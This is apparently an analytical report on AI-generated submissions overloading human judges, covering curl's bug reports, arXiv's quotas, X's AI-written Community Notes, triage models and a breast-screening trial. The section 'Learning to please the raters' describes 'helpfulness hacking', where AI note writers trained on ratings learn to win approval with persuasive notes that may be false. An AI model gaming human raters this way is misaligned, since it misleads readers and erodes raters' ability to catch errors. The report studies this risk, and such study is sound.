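Software maintainers have the same problem with fewer people. The growing backlog at Apache DataFusion, described in the first section, consists of code changes. Maintainers also have to review security reports, which they can't safely ignore because any one might describe a flaw that attackers could use.

The best-known case is curl, a program for transferring data over the internet that runs on billions of devices. From 2019 the project paid bug bounties, or rewards for finding security flaws. Its leader, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in July 2025 that only about 5% of that year's reports were genuine, down from more than 15% in earlier years. Each report occupied three or four of the team's seven members for at least half an hour each, and sometimes for up to three hours. At the minimum of three people for half an hour each, the team spent about 30 hours on reports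 for every real flaw it found, compared with no more than ten before.

Stenberg judged that about 20% of the reports were AI slop (worthless AI-generated text). Another 5% were genuine, and the remaining 75% or so were wrong without being obvious slop. Some of those may have involved undetected AI use, but people have always sent in mistaken reports. A filter that removed only the slop would have saved about a fifth of the work.

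curl's bounty made bad reports profitable. It paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws, an average of over $1,100 each. At that rate, a report with a 1% chance of being right was worth about $11 to its sender, who could produce it with AI in a few minutes. curl stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026 to remove this incentive, but that means serious researchers no longer get paid either.

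AI tools have also helped find real faults in curl. In September 2025 the security researcher Joshua Rogers sent the project a long list of possible problems he had found with AI tools, and the maintainers made about 50 fixes as a result. Most of the faults fixed were ordinary bugs rather than security flaws, but a ban on AI-assisted reports would have excluded Rogers's entire list.

More accurate reports may not reduce maintainers' workload. A maintainer can close a false report once its error is clear, while a true one needs a fix, a review of the fix and often a new release. If AI reports become more accurate but no less frequent, maintainers will spend less time rejecting reports and more time fixing bugs. That is a much better use of their time, but they may still not have enough time to fix everything.

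Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025) studied how the introduction of GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant that suggests code, affected the way maintainers of open-source projects spent their time. Less experienced contributors became more productive, but their code needed more rework. Experienced core developers reviewed 6.5% more code and produced 19% less original code. This suggests that even a modest increase in reviewing can displace a lot of other work. The early Copilot only helped people write code, so the study doesn't measure how much work it takes to review changes that AI programs write and submit largely by themselves.

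### Limiting what comes in

The most direct remedy is a quota. Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each person to two submissions per calendar month and three active submissions at a time. Moderators could already restrict unusually prolific submitters at their discretion. Boboris calls the new rule a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. X also sets quotas for the AI programs that write community notes.

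The limit may have kept out a tenth of the papers that arXiv would otherwise have received in October, the first month it applied. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions that month, 4% more than in September. October is normally busier than September, and in 2024 submissions rose by about a sixth between the two months, to around 24,000. A similar rise in 2026 would have brought the total to about 47,000. Comparing one month with one earlier year gives only weak evidence either way.

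Naito treats a quota as a way to stop growth in volume, but it does so only if the number of submitters stays the same. At two papers each, about 21,000 people could submit as many papers as arXiv received in October. If AI allows more people to write papers, the total can keep growing even if everyone obeys the quota.

The limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, not to all its authors, so the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around it by having different members submit. A group of ten can submit 20 papers a month, while a researcher working alone can submit only two, so the rule favours groups. Avasthi (2026) objects that the limit ties the pace of published science to the time volunteer moderators have, even when researchers with AI tools can do sound work much faster. Rejected papers also count towards the limit, so a newcomer whose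 first paper is rejected has used half the month's allowance, though most newcomers don't need to submit three papers in a month.

People may respond to a quota by putting more into each submission, which makes each one take longer to judge. Naito regards this as a serious weakness of quotas. At arXiv it could be an improvement, because moderators complain of "salami" papers, in which authors divide one study into several articles. If three thin papers take an hour each to check and the combined paper takes two hours, moderators save an hour.

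Fees work differently because they let people submit as much as they can pay for. With a $20 fee, someone submitting the hypothetical curl report with a 1% chance of being right would expect to lose money, while someone with an even chance would still expect to gain more than $500. The fee keeps a minimum price on submissions as AI makes them easier to write, but it doesn't stop volume from growing if AI also makes them more likely to succeed.

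Patent offices have long charged fees, and applicants adapt to them. The European Patent Office raised its fees for extra claims in 2008. According to research that Naito cites, applicants then made fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection. Applications have grown longer for two decades at offices that charge for claims but hardly for length. In 2007 the US office tried to limit applicants to 25 claims as of right, but it withdrew the rule in 2009 after a court challenge.

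A submission fee can also pay for the judging. If each fee covered the judges' pay, capacity could grow along with submissions, provided that qualified people were available to hire. The fee might be a few dollars for a quick judgement, but at the rates assumed in the last section it would be $1,200 for a conference paper, which would exclude most students and researchers in poorer countries. Naito describes requiring a supervised wait instead for each submission above the normal limit, but only to show that such a mechanism is possible, not to recommend it. Everyone has the same number of hours, but the wait would be harder for people with disabilities, long journeys or inflexible jobs, and rich submitters could hire others to do it.

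A refundable deposit is easier on honest submitters than a fee. Suppose a site keeps a $50 deposit when its judges find a submission worthless. Someone whose work has a 5% chance of that verdict loses $2.50 on average, while someone whose junk has a 95% chance loses $47.50. Newcomers face more risk than experts because they are less sure how judges will see their work, and they still need $50 up front. Judges also have to look at each submission before the site can return the money, so a deposit saves them time only by discouraging people from submitting.

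A reviewing duty requires submitters to contribute work instead of money. Since its 2025 meeting, ICLR has required every submission to have an author registered to review. If each paper needs four reviews and brings in one person who writes four, reviews keep up with submissions at any rate of growth. But if the same person is the registered reviewer for three papers, those papers need 12 reviews and bring in only four. According to Gan's figures, ICLR has kept about four reviews per paper under this rule, but it had also done so for several years before, so the rule may only have prevented a decline. A reviewing duty lets newcomers submit without paying a fee, but it also makes some people review before they are ready, and people who review because they have to may put in little effort.

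A reputation gate limits who can submit. Since 21 January 2026, arXiv has required first-time submitters to get an endorsement from an established author in their field. Previously, an academic email address was enough. Jones (2026) quotes Ralph Wijers, chair of arXiv's editorial council, who said the rule was mostly meant to discourage "very junior, unskilled people" from sending in rubbish. The rule burdens only newcomers, especially those who know nobody established in their field. Someone who has already posted on arXiv needs no endorsement and can use AI to write as many papers as the quota allows. Eight months after the rule took effect, submissions still reached a record, though they might have been higher without it.

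The gate limits the number of submitters, and the quota limits the average number of papers each one sends. Total submissions are the product of these two numbers, so the gate and the quota together could slow growth even if neither does so alone, though newcomers would still be at a disadvantage.

Some screening rules only move the work to other people. The Decoder reports that arXiv's computer science section now takes review articles and position papers only if a journal or conference has already accepted them after peer review. This saves arXiv's moderators time, but authors must first submit these papers to peer reviewers, who are also overloaded and spend far longer on each paper.

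Punishing careless authors after they submit spares honest newcomers. In May 2026 arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors whose papers contain clear proof that they didn't check what an AI had written. Examples include invented references and leftover comments from the AI to its user, according to 404 Media. A section chair must confirm each ban, and authors can appeal, according to The Next Web. Integrity experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) approved of the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it on a large scale.

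Estimates of how many papers contain invented references differ so much that it's hard to say how much work enforcement would take. A study cited by The Next Web found at least one invented reference in about one in 277 papers in early 2026, up from one in 2,828 in 2023. At that rate, about 150 of October's submissions to arXiv would have qualified for a ban. At the rate of one in twenty mentioned earlier, for papers accepted at two computer science conferences, the number would be about 2,100. Volunteers could perhaps confirm 150 bans a month, but 2,100 would add greatly to the judgements they already have to make, and each ban could be appealed. At either rate, at least 95% of submissions would be unaffected, including any pointless paper written with AI whose author had checked the references.

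## Community Notes, where AI writes and only people rate

Unlike arXiv's limit, X's quota for an AI program rises if people have rated the program's earlier notes well. The quotas are part of an experiment in which AI programs write notes in bulk while people still do all the rating. X publishes the notes, the ratings and the scoring code, so outsiders can check much of what the company reports.

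### From request to verdict

Any user of X can request a note on a post that seems misleading. Human contributors may write notes on any post, but AI programs may write them only on posts that X lists. X compiles these lists from users' requests and other signs of doubt, such as people asking its chatbot, Grok, whether a post is true. All notes go to the same pool of raters, and AI-written notes carry a label.

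Raters mark a note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful" and can tick reasons, such as "cites good sources" or "note not needed". People who rate enough notes accurately earn the ability to write their own. Purnell points out that this is the only real reward for rating, and it means little to someone who doesn't want to write notes.

A note has one of three statuses. X shows notes that are Currently Rated Helpful to everyone who sees the post. Only contributors can see notes that are Currently Rated Not Helpful or Needs More Ratings, which is the status of all remaining notes. In practice, a note needs about ten ratings to become Helpful but, according to Miller and colleagues, only five to become Not Helpful.

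A note's status can change as ratings come in. Columbia Journalism Review describes a note that became Helpful within about three hours. The channel whose claim it corrected then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note as not helpful. About a day later, the note had lost its Helpful status. The timing doesn't prove that the appeal caused the change, but the journalists found at least 20 similar appeals from that channel and one other.

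### The scoring formula

X's program predicts each rating with the formula

r = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n

Here r is the rating that user u gives to note n, counted as 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". The first term, μ, is raters' general tendency to approve notes, and i_u is how much more or less generous rater u is than average. The number f_u represents the rater's viewpoint, which the program works out from past ratings, and f_n is the note's slant on the same scale. Their product raises the predicted rating when viewpoint and slant match and lowers it when they are opposed. The remaining term, i_n, is the approval that neither generosity nor viewpoint explains. X uses i_n as the note's helpfulness score and displays the note if the score reaches about 0.4.

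The program finds the values that best fit all the ratings together. The resulting viewpoint scale closely matches politics, even though nobody tells the program who is on the left or the right.

Suppose μ + i_u is 0.4 for every rater, and left-leaning raters have a viewpoint of −1 and right-leaning raters +1. If everyone on both sides rates a note 1, its score is 0.6. If nine left-leaning raters rate a note 1 and one right-leaning rater rates it 0, a score of 0.1 and a slant of −0.5 fit the ratings perfectly, because 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5 is 1 and 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.5 is 0. This note has 90% approval but scores only 0.1, the same as if five left-leaning raters had rated it 1 and five right-leaning raters had rated it 0.

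If only left-leaning raters have seen a note, their approval could mean that the note is good or that it suits their politics. Li and colleagues explain that the program attributes as much of this approval as it can to viewpoint, so approval from one side raises the note's score only slightly.

The program also pulls every score towards zero, so that a few lucky ratings can't put a note on display. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, give the score as roughly

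i_n = (sum of what is left of each rating) / (n + λ)

where n is the number of ratings and λ sets the strength of the pull. If each rating leaves 0.6 after the program subtracts the other terms, and λ is 5 for illustration, the score is 0.30 after five ratings, 0.40 after ten and 0.55 after fifty. Even a note that everybody likes has to wait.

Goyal and colleagues identify two weaknesses in the formula. First, the program treats newcomers as neutral until it has enough of their ratings, and ratings from neutral people affect the score most, which makes it easier to swing a verdict with new accounts. Second, after adjusting for viewpoint, the program gives careless and careful raters equal influence.

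One proposal is to replace i_n with ρ_u × i_n, where ρ_u measures how closely a person's ratings follow the quality of notes, as estimated from everyone's ratings. In a test on 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election, the new formula matched the current one's accuracy on heavily rated notes with 26 to 40% fewer ratings. Accuracy here means agreement with the crowd's eventual opinion, because there is no independent measure of helpfulness, so a mistake that most raters share would count as accurate.

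### The plan to let AI write

Li and colleagues proposed the current division of labour in 2025, in which people and AI programs would add notes to one pool and only people would rate them. AI would write notes quickly and in large numbers, including on obscure claims that no volunteer gets round to. People would still write notes where they have an advantage, such as on breaking news, niche subjects and posts whose meaning depends on how readers will interpret them.

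Li and colleagues warned in their proposal that even AI programs that chose their posts carefully could produce more notes than people can rate, or spread raters so thinly that the most important notes get too little attention. They suggested several ways to reduce the burden on raters but had not tested them.

X admitted the first AI writer on 2 September 2025. Purnell counted 93 AI notes that month and 8,109 in February 2026, while people kept writing 54,000 to 70,000 a month. By June, a single AI system run by X, the Community Writer, was producing 41% of all proposed notes.

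### How X saves ratings

Miller and colleagues describe how X tries to stop weak notes before people have to rate them. A new AI writer first submits 50 practice notes, which software checks without human raters. At least 95% of the notes must have working links, and at least 98% must pass a filter for abuse. A model trained on past ratings also estimates whether each note addresses the post's claim without adding opinions.

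The standard on this last check is low. Only 30% of the practice notes have to score better than the weakest fifth of Helpful notes, and up to 30% may score worse than the weakest twentieth. Of 65 accounts that started the process, five failed this check, 28 dropped out and 32 went on to publish notes for people to rate.

The quotas are stricter. They depend on a writer's hit rate, which is

(Helpful notes − Not Helpful notes) / all notes

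over a recent period. The main version of this figure leaves out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings, so writers don't suffer when nobody looks at their work. A writer with a hit rate of 5% may submit 15 notes a day. The limit is 50 notes at 10%, 200 at 15% and 500 at 20% or more. If eight of a writer's last ten verdicts are Not Helpful, the limit drops to two a day. The average human writer has a hit rate of about 1.4% by this measure, which would earn an AI program five notes a day.

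This steep scale gives AI writers a strong reason to avoid contested subjects. If a writer with a hit rate of 20% switches a quarter of its notes to election rumours, where raters split along party lines and every note stays undecided, its hit rate falls to 15% and its quota drops from 500 notes a day to 200. A note rated Not Helpful would lower this writer's hit rate about six times as much as an undecided one, but the rule still penalises accurate notes on divisive subjects.

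AI writers also have to choose between acting early and being sure that people want a note. X's shortest list has about 430 posts a day, all with several requests for a note, but half of them are more than ten hours old when they appear. The longest list has about 24,000 posts a day, with a median age of three hours. The Community Writer filters it with a model that predicts which posts will end up with a Helpful note, based on factors such as the text, the author's record and how many people have seen the post. The model discards 83% of the posts. The full list contains 73% of the posts on which people wrote Helpful notes, and 56% remain after the cut.

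For the posts that pass, the Community Writer drafts notes, and other models screen them. One predicts whether raters will find a note helpful. Another compares the note with 100 recent successes and 100 recent failures, and a third uses screenshots to check that the sources match any pictures or video in the post. In June 2026 the system drafted notes for about 240,000 posts, counting second attempts, and submitted about 40,000 notes, or one in six, to raters. About 3,600 of those, or one in eleven, became Helpful.

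X's last method of conserving ratings starts after people have begun rating a note. Every 60 seconds, a program checks the new ratings on each of the Community Writer's notes, grouped by the raters' viewpoints, and predicts whether the note can still succeed. It can delete a note after three or four ratings if the outlook is very poor, and from the fifth rating on it can delete notes with a somewhat better outlook. Deleted notes still count against the writer's quota, so deletion doesn't hide failures from X.

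Deletion is a form of early stopping and has the same weakness, since three hostile raters who arrive first could get a good note deleted. The loss is probably small, because the Community Writer can draft another note and people can write their own. But these notes are a partial exception to the rule that only people rate, because a program's prediction of what people would decide can replace their decision.

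### More Helpful notes from similar effort

The number of notes that became Helpful each day rose by 86% between the start of September 2025 and late September 2026. In June, the Community Writer wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of Helpful ones, but its notes received only 22% of all ratings.

These shares imply that a Helpful note from the Community Writer used about a quarter as many ratings as one from anybody else. The Community Writer's notes succeeded about 1.6 times as often as other notes, and each received about 40% as many ratings. The lower number of ratings per note contributed more, but it is harder to interpret. Deleting weak notes early saves effort. However, a popular note keeps collecting ratings long after it has enough, and those extra ratings aren't needed to reach a verdict.

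A rating saved on one note also doesn't automatically go to another. Volunteers rate what they come across and feel like rating, so someone who no longer sees a weak note may rate a better one or close the app. Miller and colleagues expect volunteers to stay active longer if more of their ratings lead to a displayed note. In June, 29% of ratings on the Community Writer's notes went to notes that became Helpful, compared with 17% of ratings on notes by the programme's top writers. It is still a guess that this higher share keeps volunteers active.

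The 86% is also a net figure. In *Briefing*, a newsletter item, DiResta (2026) and two colleagues at Indicator put the Community Writer's share of September's Helpful notes at 55%. If that is right, all other writers combined produced about a sixth fewer Helpful notes than people did a year earlier, before AI writers arrived.

### Are AI notes better?

Purnell's comparison strongly favours AI. Between September 2025 and March 2026, people gave 304 ratings to AI notes for each AI note that became Helpful, and 908 to human notes for each human note that did. Part of this threefold gap arose because 18.0% of AI notes became Helpful, about twice the 8.9% of human notes. The rest arose because AI notes received fewer ratings each, about 55 on average against 81. These averages don't measure how many ratings a note needed, which is nearer ten.

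Li and Bakker (2026) ran a fairer test in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*. They built an AI writer that published 1,614 notes on X between November 2025 and January 2026, and compared these with the 1,332 notes that people wrote on the same posts. This time a larger share of the human notes became Helpful (18.0%, against 13.1% of the AI notes).

| Comparison | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
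| Became Helpful, all notes (Purnell) | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Ratings per note, mean (Purnell) | 55 | 81 |
| Became Helpful, same posts (Li and Bakker) | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Ratings per note, median, same posts (Li and Bakker) | 22 | 51 |
| Would be Helpful, same posts and same raters (Li and Bakker) | 2.4% | 1.9% |

The choice of posts may explain much of Purnell's result. AI programs write only about posts that users have already flagged, and they can skip any that look unpromising. Li and Bakker's AI writer declined 36% of the posts it retrieved, mostly because people were unlikely to see them as misleading. On the posts it accepted, human notes succeeded twice as often as human notes in general, which suggests that much of a writer's success can come from picking the right posts. Purnell found about the same advantage for AI, though the match may be partly a coincidence because the two studies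 cover different periods and different AI writers.

Differences in exposure skew Li and Bakker's simple comparison the other way. Their program had to wait for users to flag a post, and on posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. Earlier notes are visible for longer and in a better position, so they collect more ratings. Since the formula pulls scores towards zero when there are few ratings, a later note needs better ratings to reach the same score.

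To correct for this, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. AI notes scored slightly higher, averaging 0.21 against 0.18 for human notes. The success rates in the last row of the table are low because this method discards most of the ratings, and the difference between them could easily be chance. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, the two ratings were identical 71% of the time. When they differed, people preferred the AI note 54% of the time.

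The AI notes' advantage also depended on who was rating. On the scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning raters rated AI notes about 0.10 higher than human notes, but right-leaning raters rated them only about 0.01 higher. A note needs support from both sides, so the small gain on the right matters more than the average. The evidence suggests that AI notes are about as good as human notes on the same posts, and perhaps a little better, but not three times as good.

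Both studies found that AI writers often correct things that need no correction. Li and Bakker report that 37% of critical ratings of AI notes included the complaint "note not needed", compared with 26% for human notes on the same posts. Purnell describes a note that correctly identified where a meme character came from, but the post was a joke and needed no correction. In Purnell's data, about one in six ratings of AI notes included the "note not needed" complaint. If each of those ratings took a minute and a half, together they took about 6,900 hours of volunteers' time.

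### Waiting for ratings, or blocked by disagreement

AI has added both Helpful notes and undecided ones, and most notes still never get a verdict. DiResta reports that 88% of notes are stuck at Needs More Ratings, a share that has barely changed in three years. An earlier paper, *Supernotes* (De, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), found that X displayed no note on 91% of the posts for which somebody had proposed one.

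A shortage of ratings can't fully explain why notes stay undecided. Although 54% of undecided notes have fewer than ten ratings, notes get about 80 on average. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) found that human notes had a mean of 76 raters and a median of 23, while AI notes had a mean of 33 and a median of 12, which is barely enough for a verdict.

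Collaborative Notes, the newer feature that De and colleagues were studying, shows how easily a design can waste ratings. Since February 2026, Grok has drafted notes that contributors both rate and suggest changes to. If Grok accepts a suggestion, the new version counts as a separate note and has to collect ratings again. Only 41% of the people who rated a first version came back to rate the second, and by the fifth version only 22% were left.

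The revisions improved the notes, but only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached Helpful status, compared with 9.0% of human notes and 14.1% of other AI notes from the same period. The median collaborative note had five raters across all its versions, half the number it effectively needed. These notes may also have dealt with harder or less visible posts, since 76% of the posts had no other note. De and colleagues suggest carrying ratings over from one version to the next and adjusting them using ratings from people who rated both.

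Other notes may have plenty of ratings, but X's filter holds them back because their support comes mostly from one side. More ratings from that side won't help. X leaves these notes undecided instead of marking them Not Helpful, in case people with other views approve of them later. By Purnell's count, the filter held back 69% of undecided AI notes, and the other 31% had too few ratings.

That 31% is well below Miller and colleagues' 54%, but the figures don't contradict each other. Purnell counted AI notes up to March and sorted them by whether the filter had blocked them. Miller and colleagues counted all undecided notes in June and sorted them by number of ratings. If a note had six ratings, nearly all from one side, Purnell could count it as blocked while Miller and colleagues counted it as short of ratings.

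Purnell calculates that if people rated all 7,040 AI notes that were short of ratings, about 6,200 more would become Helpful, which would double the total. This assumes that they would succeed as often as notes with a final verdict, 89% of which were Helpful. But that 89% leaves out every note that got enough ratings and was then stopped by the filter. When those are included, only 26% of adequately rated AI notes became Helpful, and at that rate the 7,040 notes would yield about 1,800 more. The estimate of 6,200 is therefore very optimistic, though the true number could be higher than 1,800, since obscure posts may divide people less.

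Elections show the limits of the rule most clearly. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports that NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, found no displayed note for 93.1% of the false claims it examined about the US midterms. That figure doesn't separate claims that had no note from claims whose notes were unrated or blocked. But DiResta, who runs an AI writer for election claims, found that well-supported corrections often fail to appear on intensely partisan subjects, a problem that writing notes faster can't solve. X could display more of these notes by relaxing the rule, but the notes would lose some of the agreement across camps that makes them credible.

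Waiting for ratings also accounts for much of the delay before a correction appears. *Beyond the Crowd* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) examined 30,791 notes on health claims, almost all from before AI writers arrived. The median first note appeared 10.4 hours after the post, and its first verdict took another 7.2 hours. AI can greatly shorten the first delay. The Community Writer sees some posts within nine minutes, and when it and another writer both propose notes on a post, its note comes first 60% of the time. But Purnell found hardly any difference in the second delay, with a median of 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 for human ones. One in ten notes that got a verdict waited about 45 hours for it.

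Those hours matter because false posts spread quickly. Miller and colleagues cite research showing that reposts drop by 46% once a note is attached. If a post gets most of its reposts on the first day, a note that appears on the second day is too late to prevent most of them. AI has removed much of the delay in writing notes, so most further gains in speed will have to come from faster ratings.

### Learning to please the raters

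X uses ratings to train AI writers as well as to judge their notes. Li and colleagues call this reinforcement learning from community feedback. In their design, a model predicts how people with different viewpoints would rate a draft. The system uses those predictions to estimate the draft's score, i_n, and trains the writer to write notes that score higher. The Community Writer includes a version of Grok trained on Community Notes data to write notes that people will find helpful, though Miller and colleagues don't say whether X trained it with this exact method.

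A writer trained this way learns to get good ratings, which doesn't always mean being accurate. Li and colleagues warn of "helpfulness hacking", in which a model gets better at writing persuasive, neutral-sounding notes that may be false. Suppose 5% of a writer's notes are wrong and raters approve wrong notes half as often as sound ones. Then about 2.6% of the displayed notes are wrong. If training leads raters to approve wrong notes as often as sound ones, the share rises to 5%, and the ratings no longer filter out errors.

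This pressure also comes from steps other than training. The Community Writer picks the best of several drafts, rejects most of the ones it picks, and deletes notes that do poorly early on. Nearly all these steps select for predicted approval. One exception is the screenshot check, which compares a note with its sources but covers only posts with pictures or video.

Wu and colleagues provide the main evidence that raters can be fooled. They took 634 health notes that raters had found Helpful and used the AI model GPT-4.1 to compare each note with its sources. About 11% cited sources that were irrelevant to the claim. Another 14% cited relevant sources but misrepresented them. Two human experts reviewed the 89 notes in this second group and found misreadings, overgeneralisations and claims that the sources didn't support.

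Wu and colleagues conclude that raters often reward fluent writing over accuracy, but they didn't vary how well the notes were written, so they can't tell whether fluency affected the ratings. A note can also be true and still have a bad source. In one of their examples, a post claimed that the American Heart Association had linked COVID-19 vaccines to irreversible heart conditions in 90% of vaccinated people. The note cited a page about heart disease that didn't mention vaccines, but a note rejecting the claim would still be right. This may explain how a quarter of Helpful health notes failed a check of their sources while another study found 97% of notes on COVID-19 and vaccines entirely accurate.

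The study does show fairly well that many raters don't open the links or don't read them closely, which is unsurprising if a rating takes a minute and a half. People wrote all the notes in the sample, so the study doesn't show that AI writers exploit this weakness, but a system trained on millions of ratings could readily find it.

Some evidence points the other way. Li and Bakker found that raters were more likely to say that AI notes had good sources, and according to independent ratings of the websites, AI notes did cite slightly more credible ones. Raters are therefore responding to a real difference. But a link to Reuters looks reassuring whether or not the article supports the note, so raters could still be making the kind of error that Wu and colleagues found.

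Li and colleagues also worry that training on ratings will make notes more alike. The formula penalises anything that one side dislikes, so a model could learn to write in a bland, inoffensive style and leave out facts that one side finds unwelcome. They suggest rewarding some originality as well as high scores. That might make the style more varied, but including an accurate fact that one side rejects would still lower a note's score.

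Miller and colleagues report how often people approve the Community Writer's notes, but not how often the notes are accurate. Someone could estimate this by drawing 200 of a month's roughly 3,600 Helpful notes at random and spending half an hour checking each against its sources. If a tenth of the notes were wrong, this sample would give the error rate to within about four percentage points. The checking would take 100 hours, whereas volunteers spend about 120,000 hours a month rating notes, assuming a minute and a half per rating.

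## Choosing which items people judge

X's Community Writer discards most posts and drafts before any volunteer sees them. This is a form of *triage*, a quick first sorting that decides which submissions people look at, and in what order. In the simplest two-stage version, a quick screen, usually an AI model, scores all K submissions, and people then check the B with the highest scores.

Triage lets people spend the same amount of time on items that are more worth checking. These are harmful posts for a moderator and genuine security reports for curl's maintainers, who found that only about one report in twenty was genuine.

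### How much a screen can add

Lei You (2026), in *Epistemic Throughput*, derives a formula for how much people can learn this way:

gain ≈ I_ver × B × (p + c√(JK / B))

The gain is the uncertainty that the checks remove, measured in bits. K is the number of items the screen scores, B is the number people can check, and p is the share of all items that are useful to check. I_ver is the information people get from checking one useful item, while a useless item gives them none. J is the screen's quality, measured as the number of bits its score gives about whether an item is useful. The constant c is at most about 0.59, and with that value the formula gives an upper limit on the gain from any screen.

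The part in brackets is the upper limit on the share of checked items that are useful. Suppose people can check 100 of 10,000 items, 2% of the items are useful, and J is 0.001 bits. Then JK / B is 0.1, its square root is 0.32, and multiplying by 0.59 gives 0.19. Adding the 2% gives a limit of about 21%, compared with 2% if people pick items at random. In this example, J is less than 1% of the information needed to identify every useful item.

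The limit is loose when useful items are rare, so it makes weak screens look much better than they are. By the definition of J, the highest share any screen could reach in this example is about 9%, and only if it used all its information to pick out the top 100. If the scores follow a bell curve, the share is less than 4%. Such a screen ranks a useful item above a useless one only about 57% of the time, which is hardly better than chance. A screen that ranked them correctly 80% of the time would raise the share to about 22%.

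Adding more items to the pool also helps less than the formula suggests. With the same 100 checks, going from 10,000 items to 100,000 multiplies the second term in the brackets by about 3.2, but You shows that the real benefit depends on how far the best scores stand out from the rest. If the scores follow a bell curve, extreme scores are very rare and the benefit grows only logarithmically, so ten times as many items would raise the screen's contribution by about a quarter. If a few items stand out enormously, the contribution can double or more. You suggests checking whether doubling the pool improves the best few candidates. If it hardly does, further screening isn't worth much.

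A good screen makes better use of the judgements people can make, but it still leaves most of the useful items unchecked. The 10,000 items include 200 useful ones, of which 22 are found and 178 are missed. Even a perfect screen would miss 100. The misses matter most where items take effect without being checked, as on Wikipedia.

The model in You's paper also doesn't include anyone trying to fool the screen, though the paper acknowledges that people can design submissions to imitate whatever a screen rewards. If somebody uses AI to submit 100 worthless items that outscore everything else, people will use all 100 checks on them and find nothing useful. Submitters who can try repeatedly will learn what scores well, so an open system that relies on a screen also needs to limit how much each person can submit.

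### Deciding when to ask a person

In You's model, an item that people don't check gets no verdict. Many systems instead let an AI model decide some items and pass the others to people. Researchers call the training of such systems *learning to defer*.

Suppose a site has 1,000 items and its judges have time for 200. One rule is to send them the 200 items about which the AI is least certain, but this achieves little if people find those items just as hard.

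| Kind of item | Number | AI is right | Person is right | Extra right verdicts if people judge them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 200 | 55% | 60% | 10 |
| Dependent on context | 200 | 70% | 95% | 50 |
| Routine | 600 | 99% | 98% | −6 |

The AI is least certain about the ambiguous items, but people add five times as much by judging the ones that depend on context. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (Wu, Kher and Smyth, 2026) proves that when people can take only a fixed share of the items, the best policy in general is to give them the ones on which their advantage over the AI is largest. An item goes to a person only if the person's advantage exceeds a threshold, which rises until the number of items matches the time available. In the example, any threshold between 5 and 25 percentage points sends people exactly the 200 items that depend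 on context.

A real system has to learn which judge is better at which items. In tests that paired AI classifiers, language models, or a human annotator and an image-recognition program, Wu and colleagues found that their method consistently beat random assignment with the same workloads. It didn't always beat the better of the two working alone, since a fixed workload can force the weaker one to take items it handles badly. The method also received the right answer after every item, a big advantage that sites relying on human judges usually don't have.

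Sending people a fixed share of items is too rigid when submissions arrive in bursts. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites figures from 2023 of 60 billion Facebook posts a month for about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts per reviewer. At 30 seconds a post, each reviewer would need about 33,000 hours a month to review their share. Platforms typically let AI decide on posts with very high or very low scores and send people the posts that score between two fixed thresholds. On a busy day, too many posts fall between the thresholds and the queue grows.

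Lykouris and Weng's rule compares the expected harm of relying on the AI for a post with the delay that one more review would cause for other posts. It estimates the delay from the number of similar posts already waiting, so it sends reviewers fewer posts when the queue is long. In simulations, the rule did substantially better than rules that ignored the queue. Their model assumes that reviewers are always right, which favours sending them more posts.

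Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, also allow for tiredness. Their program counts the items a person has judged in a session and can give hard items to the AI once it predicts that the person's accuracy has dropped. It beat methods that treat people's accuracy as constant, but only in tests with simulated people. Their accuracy depends on how many items they have judged, not on how hard the items are, and in one setting it rises to 100% and then falls to 70%. The nurses on the Swedish helpline showed no sign of decision fatigue after 26 calls, so the method should be tested on real judges before a system relies on it.

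### A randomised trial in breast screening

The best evidence that triage works in practice comes from medicine. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to AI-supported screening. In the AI-supported group, a program scored each examination from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains that one radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

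Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected*, reported the readings and cancers found. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, added the final results after two years of follow-up. The counts of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings, come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

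| Result | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

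With AI support, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers than without it. They found 5.5 cancers per 1,000 readings, up from 2.4, and the rate of false alarms barely changed.

Finding more cancers at screening isn't enough to show that the method is safe, because some of them might never have caused harm. Interval cancers are a better test, since they include the ones that radiologists missed and tend to be more aggressive. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI support, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The trial therefore doesn't show that AI support prevents interval cancers, but it does show that AI support is unlikely to increase them by 20% or more, the limit the researchers had set in advance.

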